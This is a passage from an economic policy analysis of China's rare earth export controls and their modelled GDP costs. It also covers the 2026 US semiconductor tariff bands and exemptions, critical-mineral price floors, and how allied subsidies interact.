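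Almost everything depends on the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and other inputs. If an industry keeps its other inputs at their normal level, the model's formula for its combined inputs, as a fraction of normal, is

[(1 − s) + s × m^((ε − 1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε − 1))

where s is the share of rare earths in its spending on inputs, m is the fraction of the normal rare earth supply that remains, and ε is the elasticity. American vehicle makers spend only 0.046 percent of their input budget on rare earths and magnets. With m = 0.2 and ε = 0.8, losing four-fifths of the metal reduces their combined inputs by just 0.09 percent. With ε = 0.015, it reduces them by 78 percent, because the other inputs are of little use without the magnets.

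The paper uses the lower elasticity for the first year and the higher one for horizons beyond five years. The higher one is close to what Alfaro and colleagues estimated for transport equipment. In the first year GDP falls by 1.8 percent in Japan, 1.5 percent in the United States and 1.2 percent in Germany. With the higher elasticity, the average loss across the six countries studied is 0.006 percent. The elasticity between rare earths and other inputs accounts for about 97 percent of the difference between the two cases. Germany's position is less certain because it depends on how GDP is measured. The figures above value GDP at import prices. In real GDP, Germany loses 2.1 percent and the United States 1.5 percent.

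The model may understate the first-year losses from an 80 percent cut in rare earth supply. It estimates that American vehicle output would fall by 9 percent, more than output in any other US industry. But if every user needs rare earths in almost fixed proportions, some industries would have to shrink by far more than 9 percent. A likely explanation for the low estimate is that the paper calculates the effect of a large shock by scaling up the effect of a small one. On the other hand, the model leaves out stockpiles, which would reduce losses in the first months, and Bogmans and colleagues present the cut as a stress test, not a forecast.

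Even so, the projected loss from rare earth controls is far larger than that from controls on gallium and germanium. The U.S. Geological Survey estimated that a complete stop in Chinese exports of those two metals would reduce American GDP by about 0.01 percent. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap helps explain why the United States made concessions over rare earths within months.

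The IEA gives a much larger figure, estimating that full implementation of the October rules could put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk. This measures exposure, not expected losses. Bogmans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a $100,000 truck that contains a rare earth catalyst. An at-risk measure counts the whole $100,000, even if the manufacturer could find another catalyst or build fewer trucks instead of none. Totals based on the value of production can also count a motor twice, once when its maker sells it and again as part of a car.

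Such a measure can also understate the loss, because it leaves out firms that use no rare earths themselves but sell to those that do. When Bogmans and colleagues count only value added, which avoids double counting, American production that relies on rare earths comes to 0.8 percent of GDP, less than the 1.5 percent loss in their model. The $6.5 trillion figure is useful for showing how widely manufacturers use rare earths, but it is not an estimate of the loss from a Chinese cut-off.

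### How long China's leverage lasts

The controls worked fairly well as a bargaining threat. China obtained H20 sales in June 2025 and a pause in the affiliates rule in November. According to CSIS, the United States then effectively stopped taking export control actions that might affect China until the rule on remote computing a year later. But most of the restrictions the United States gave up were new. The software and ethane restrictions were weeks old when it agreed to lift them, and the affiliates rule had been in force for little more than a month. China had wanted much more, and Vice Premier He Lifeng had reportedly asked in September for the full removal of American export controls, according to IFP's *How to Implement an Operation Warp Speed for Rare Earths* (2025), a think-tank report.

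IFP argued at the time that concessions on chip technology would encourage China to escalate again, and that the United States should negotiate only over tariffs and other economic measures. The evidence since then is mixed. China won concessions in June and escalated in October, but only after the United States had introduced the affiliates rule. China has not used rare earths against the United States since the truce, even after the rule on remote computing.

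The argument against using the controls frequently is that customers adapt. In the IMF model, a threat that could cost the United States 1.5 percent of GDP this year would cost it almost nothing once manufacturers have had more than five years to find substitutes. Evidence from after 2010 in Vekasi and in Alfaro and colleagues also suggests that customers adapt. US leverage has weakened in the same way. When the United States briefly restricted chip-design software in 2025, the Chinese government moved funding to domestic developers, and CSIS reports that the effort continued after the restriction ended.

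There are early signs of a similar shift in rare earths. The IEA reports that rare earth refining became slightly less concentrated over the two years to 2025 because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia, while refining of most other minerals became more concentrated. Governments are also funding mines and refineries. But China still has 88 percent of the capacity to separate light rare earths, even though its share of mining them fell from 97 percent in 2010 to 58 percent in 2024. Its share of heavy rare earth separation is 97 percent.

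New plants outside China also cost more to build and run. The IEA found only one equipment supplier outside China for an important process in magnet making, whose prices are reportedly more than ten times higher. By 2035, it expects refining capacity outside China to reach about two-thirds of the supply mined outside China, and magnet capacity only a third. At that pace, China's leverage over heavy rare earths and magnets will probably last into the 2030s, though manufacturers that can redesign their products will escape it sooner.

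The controls on equipment and know-how could therefore matter more in the long run than the 0.1 percent threshold, because they slow the construction of competing plants. China has paused its October controls on both, but it did not suspend its 2023 ban on exporting refining technology. Each extension of the pause gives foreign producers more time to order Chinese machinery. It also leaves their customers two months from a possible shortage, which gives those customers a good reason to sign contracts with the foreign producers.

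## US semiconductor tariffs and competing subsidies, 2025 to 2026

The Commerce Department opened a Section 232 investigation into imports of semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and products containing chips on 1 April 2025, three days before China began requiring licenses for rare earth exports, so the US chip tariff did not start as a response to those controls. Trump threatened rates as high as 100 percent before and after the investigation opened, according to American Action Forum's *A Semi Semiconductor Tariff*. When he proposed 100 percent in August 2025, CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout* estimated that AI servers could cost up to 75 percent more. The chip industry responded mainly by asking about exemptions. In its *SIA Statement on Semiconductor Tariffs Announcement* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association cited $630 billion of investment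 in 28 states and asked what relief companies manufacturing in the United States would get.

Commerce sent its report to the president on 22 December 2025 but has not published it. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the proclamation Trump signed on 14 January 2026 and published in the Federal Register, summarizes the findings. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs. Commerce recommended acting in two phases. The first was a 25 percent tariff on a very narrow group of chips during negotiations with the countries that make them. The second was a broader tariff at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Trump adopted the first phase and kept the second as an option.

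### Which chips owe the duty

The 25 percent duty took effect on 15 January. It applies to chips that fall within one of two bands of speed and memory bandwidth, and to computer equipment containing those chips. The measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. AMD's MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion, for a TPP of about 20,900.

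| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| First band | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Second band | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |

The tariff does not apply to Nvidia's older H100, which has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory. It also does not apply to the company's newer Blackwell chips, which are too fast for both bands. Because the tariff leaves out the most advanced imports, it was probably not designed to protect American chipmakers.

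The bands make more sense as a description of two products that the administration had decided to let China buy. The proclamation does not name the products, but Supply Chain Dive reports that the accompanying White House fact sheet does. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains how the tariff applies to these sales, of which Trump had said the United States would take 25 percent. Alongside the tariff, BIS introduced a licensing policy that allows exports to China only if an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. Because the chips are made abroad, they have to be imported for testing, which triggers the duty.

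Chips that stay in the United States almost always avoid the tariff through an end-use exemption, which depends on what the buyer will do with the product. The proclamation exempts chips for US data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civilian industry and the public sector, and lets the commerce secretary add other uses. The data-centre exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so an established company with a smaller site would have to qualify some other way.

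An accelerator with an import value of $30,000 incurs a 25% duty, or $7,500, if the importer plans to test it and send it on to China, but no duty if it is going into a large American data centre. Importers who re-export a product can normally reclaim nearly all the duty, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules this out, so the US Treasury keeps the $7,500 and the import duty works as an export tax. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the charge is an import duty.

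### The wider tariff that has not arrived

The proclamation required the commerce secretary to update the president on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, reported on 27 August that Commerce had not published the update. The proclamation does not require publication, so the president may still have received it on time.

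Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, calculates that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, with almost none paying the duty, and attributes this to the data-centre exemption. The exemption probably explains only part of this, because servers built around Blackwell chips fall outside the two bands the duty covers and would owe nothing even without the exemption. Ending it would therefore have a large effect only if the government also widened the bands.

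By late August, officials were discussing new tariffs on foreign semiconductors. *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that the plan would have covered consumer electronics and servers. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was coming but companies committed to American manufacturing would be exempt (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). A week later, Trump told a rally in Dallas that Taiwan would have to pay 50, 100 or 200 percent. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that in early December, after a groundbreaking ceremony at TSMC's Arizona site, he raised the figure to as much as 300 percent for companies without American plants. None of these rates has become law.

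The threats may still be influencing investment. Under an agreement reached this year, Taiwanese companies that build chip plants in the United States can import a quota of chips free of Section 232 duties, according to *川普再喊台灣晶片課200%重稅* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese investor magazine 理財周刊. If a 25 percent tariff covered all chips, a quota worth $1 billion would save its holder $250 million. The government would be subsidizing the plant without spending from its budget, but only if companies believe the tariff is coming.

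It is hard to say how much investment the tariff threats have caused. TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production at the end of 2024, before the investigation opened, and demand for AI chips would justify some expansion anyway. The announcements are also hard to add up. Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, put TSMC's potential total at $365 billion on 4 December. The US government had announced $265 billion in July, and TSMC has reportedly corrected the $365 billion figure to $265 billion.

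American export controls have also worked against the tariff's purpose. Lee reports that Solidigm, a subsidiary of the South Korean memory maker SK hynix, has cancelled two New York plants that would have cost about $45 billion. SK hynix had expected to pay for them partly with revenue from a larger factory in Dalian, China, but could not get US approval to ship more American equipment there.

The latest round of tariff proposals also excludes chips. On 25 November the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that 14 economies had built up too much manufacturing capacity. It acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States respond to foreign practices it considers unreasonable. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists draft ceilings of 20 percent for China and 15 percent for Taiwan, Japan, South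 Korea and the European Union, although Lee gives 25 percent for South Korea. In its finding against South Korea, the USTR objects that two companies sell more than 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Yet 안 (2026) reports in the South Korean newspaper ETNews that the proposed tariffs exclude critical minerals, and also exclude semiconductors because Section 232 already covers them. Requests to speak at the hearings are due by 5 January 2027.

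### What ending the data-centre exemption would cost

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. These three companies are among the largest builders of data centres and would pay much of the tariff. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) calculates that a 25 percent duty would add 15.6 percent to the cost of building a data centre, leading companies to move abroad, cancel or delay about a fifth of the construction planned for 2026 to 2030. The association puts the loss at $450 billion over the five years, or $90 billion a year, and says 243,000 jobs would be at risk.

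The assumed 20 percent cut in construction after a 15.6 percent cost increase is reasonable. It means that construction falls by about 1.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in cost. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, uses 1.15 percent for information technology products in general, which would give a cut of 18 percent.

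The step from lost construction to lost GDP is less convincing. For a 25 percent duty to raise costs by 15.6 percent, imported equipment must be about 62 percent of the total (15.6/25). Cancelling spending on imports does not reduce GDP, so on the association's own figures the direct loss would be closer to 38 percent of $90 billion, or $34 billion a year. Some of that is only delayed, and the estimate assumes a tariff that covers far more than the H200 and MI325X, but it leaves out whatever the missing data centres would have produced.

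Other estimates vary widely with the assumed tariff. American Action Forum finds that a 25 percent chip tariff with many exemptions could raise costs by $4 billion. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* estimates that a 100 percent tariff on all chips and products containing them would add $1.4 trillion in costs, though CSIS does not expect the administration to go that far.

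### Is the chip tariff retaliation?

The US semiconductor duty was probably not retaliation against China. It applies to the products of every country, and its stated aim is to increase domestic production. The proclamation does not present it as a response to any foreign restriction. The duty also arrived alongside a relaxation of US export controls that let Chinese companies apply to buy chips the United States had been withholding, so it looks more like a charge for that concession than a punishment.

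The stated aim doesn't explain the first phase very well either, because a duty that exempts nearly every American use gives buyers little reason to switch to American chips. Its clearest effect is to collect money on sales to China, so in strategic trade theory it resembles Eaton and Grossman's export tax more than a protective tariff. China's mineral licensing also raises prices for foreign buyers, but only the American measure brings in government revenue.

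The United States is using the threatened second phase of tariffs as a bargaining tool, mainly to get factories from Taiwan and South Korea. Chinese analysts describe it similarly. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry group in Beijing, said that Washington was using access to its market to decide where chip companies invest (Ma, 2026, *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*).

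A separate action on Chinese chips comes closer to retaliation, though it responds to China's industrial policy and not to a Chinese trade restriction. On 23 December 2025, the day after Commerce delivered its report, the USTR concluded a Section 301 case against China's semiconductor industry and announced a new tariff. It set the rate at 0 percent until 23 June 2027, on top of the existing 50 percent tariff on Chinese chips. EY (2025) infers that the delay was meant to avoid upsetting the truce. The USTR has until 24 May 2027 to announce the new rate, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors*, and can change the schedule. Scheduling the tariff without setting its later rate is a useful threat, because it adds no duty now but gives China a reason to avoid provoking a high one.

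### Negotiation instead of a minerals tariff

On the same day as the chip tariff, Trump decided against an immediate tariff on processed critical minerals, although Commerce had found that these imports also threatened national security. The second proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Processed Critical Minerals and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), reports that net imports made up the entire US supply of 12 critical minerals in 2024 and at least half the supply of another 29. American companies mine rare earths but have to send much of the material abroad for refining and then buy it back.

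Trump ordered officials to negotiate with trading partners and to update him within 180 days, by mid-July 2026. He also left open the possibility of minimum import prices. This caution makes economic sense because a tariff on a metal that no American company refines would raise costs for American manufacturers long before it led anyone to build a US refinery. Such a tariff might also have given China a reason to end the truce.

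The proclamation directs negotiators to consider price floors, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises to promote them among allies. A price floor is a guaranteed minimum price that protects new producers from cheaper supply. It addresses the main risk of building a refinery outside China, that Chinese producers could lower their prices once it opens.

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, the owner of the Mountain Pass mine. It also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare earth material in magnets. If the market price is $70, the government pays the remaining $40, or $40 million on a thousand tonnes. If Chinese producers cut the price to $50, they lose revenue on everything they sell while MP Materials still receives $110, so they can no longer drive the company out of business by underselling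 it. However, the government has to pay more whenever China lowers its price.

A minimum import price puts the cost on buyers instead of taxpayers, but American magnet makers would then pay more for their metal than foreign competitors, who could undersell them with finished magnets. The government therefore has to protect the finished product too. It did so in August 2026 for polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells and chip wafers, when it combined minimum import prices with a 15 percent tariff on derivative products, as The Korea Times' *Trump signs proclamation imposing 15% tariff on polysilicon derivative products* (2026) reports. If allies adopted the same minimum price for minerals, their manufacturers and American ones would at least face equal costs.

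Neither kind of price floor guarantees that anyone will buy the metal. Covington's *Trump Administration Announces Results of Critical Minerals Investigation Under Section 232* (2026) argues that offtake agreements, in which a customer commits to future purchases, may attract even more investment than price floors.

### Are the subsidies competing?

Governments committed about $65 billion to minerals in 2025, according to the IEA. In February 2026 the United States added Project Vault, a mineral stockpile for manufacturers, financed mainly by a $10 billion loan from the US Export-Import Bank. A stockpile doesn't increase production, but it can supply manufacturers during the first months of a cut-off.

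Chip subsidies are older and look more like the race that Brander and Spencer described. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for plants and suppliers. China set up its third national chip investment fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The two sums are not directly comparable, because China's fund buys shares and is meant to earn a return. The United States moved in the same direction in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, paid for largely with grants the company had already been promised.

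These subsidies differ from the ones in the model in two ways. Buying shares in a company doesn't commit the company to export more, although it can determine whether a plant gets built, as in the aircraft example. The model also assumes that the profits stay in the country that pays the subsidy, but when the United States supports a plant owned by TSMC or SK hynix, most of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere. The United States gains production on its own territory, which fits a security motive better than a profit motive.

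The distinction matters because subsidies for secure supply affect other countries differently. Suppose two allies are each considering building a refinery at a net cost of 10. Either refinery could supply both countries if China cut off exports, so it would reduce each country's expected losses by 7.

| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A does not build | A 0, B 0 | A 7, B −3 |
| A builds | A −3, B 7 | A 4, B 4 |

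In the profit-shifting example, B's subsidy lowered A's gain from 16 to 9. Here, B's refinery raises A's gain from 0 to 7. Both games are prisoner's dilemmas, but governments competing for profits subsidize too much, whereas allies seeking secure supply build too little because each would rather rely on the other's refinery. The allies would benefit from an agreement to spend more.

According to an IMF model published in April 2026, if the United States alone subsidized refining until it could meet 25 percent of its rare earth needs instead of 10 percent, the cost would equal 141 percent of the annual US rare earth market. Coordinating with other countries would lower the cost to 96 percent, a saving of about a third. In practice, one way countries might save money is by pooling their demand for equipment, since suppliers outside China are few and expensive.

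Self-sufficiency is costly. The extra refining would meet 15 percent of demand, so acting alone would cost about nine times the annual value of the additional output (141/15), and acting together about six times. Because the market is small, this is still a modest sum compared with the 1.5 percent of GDP that the United States could lose in the first year of an 80 percent cut in supply, but the subsidy would prevent only part of that loss.

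The benefit to allies also depends on what the new plants make and who can buy it. A subsidized American magnet factory takes customers from Japanese magnet makers in ordinary years. It adds to Japan's security in a crisis only if allies keep selling to each other when supplies run short. The United States is testing their willingness to do so by proposing new tariffs on Japan, South Korea and the European Union while asking allies for a common price floor. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, argues that those tariffs will set back American efforts to deal with global excess capacity.
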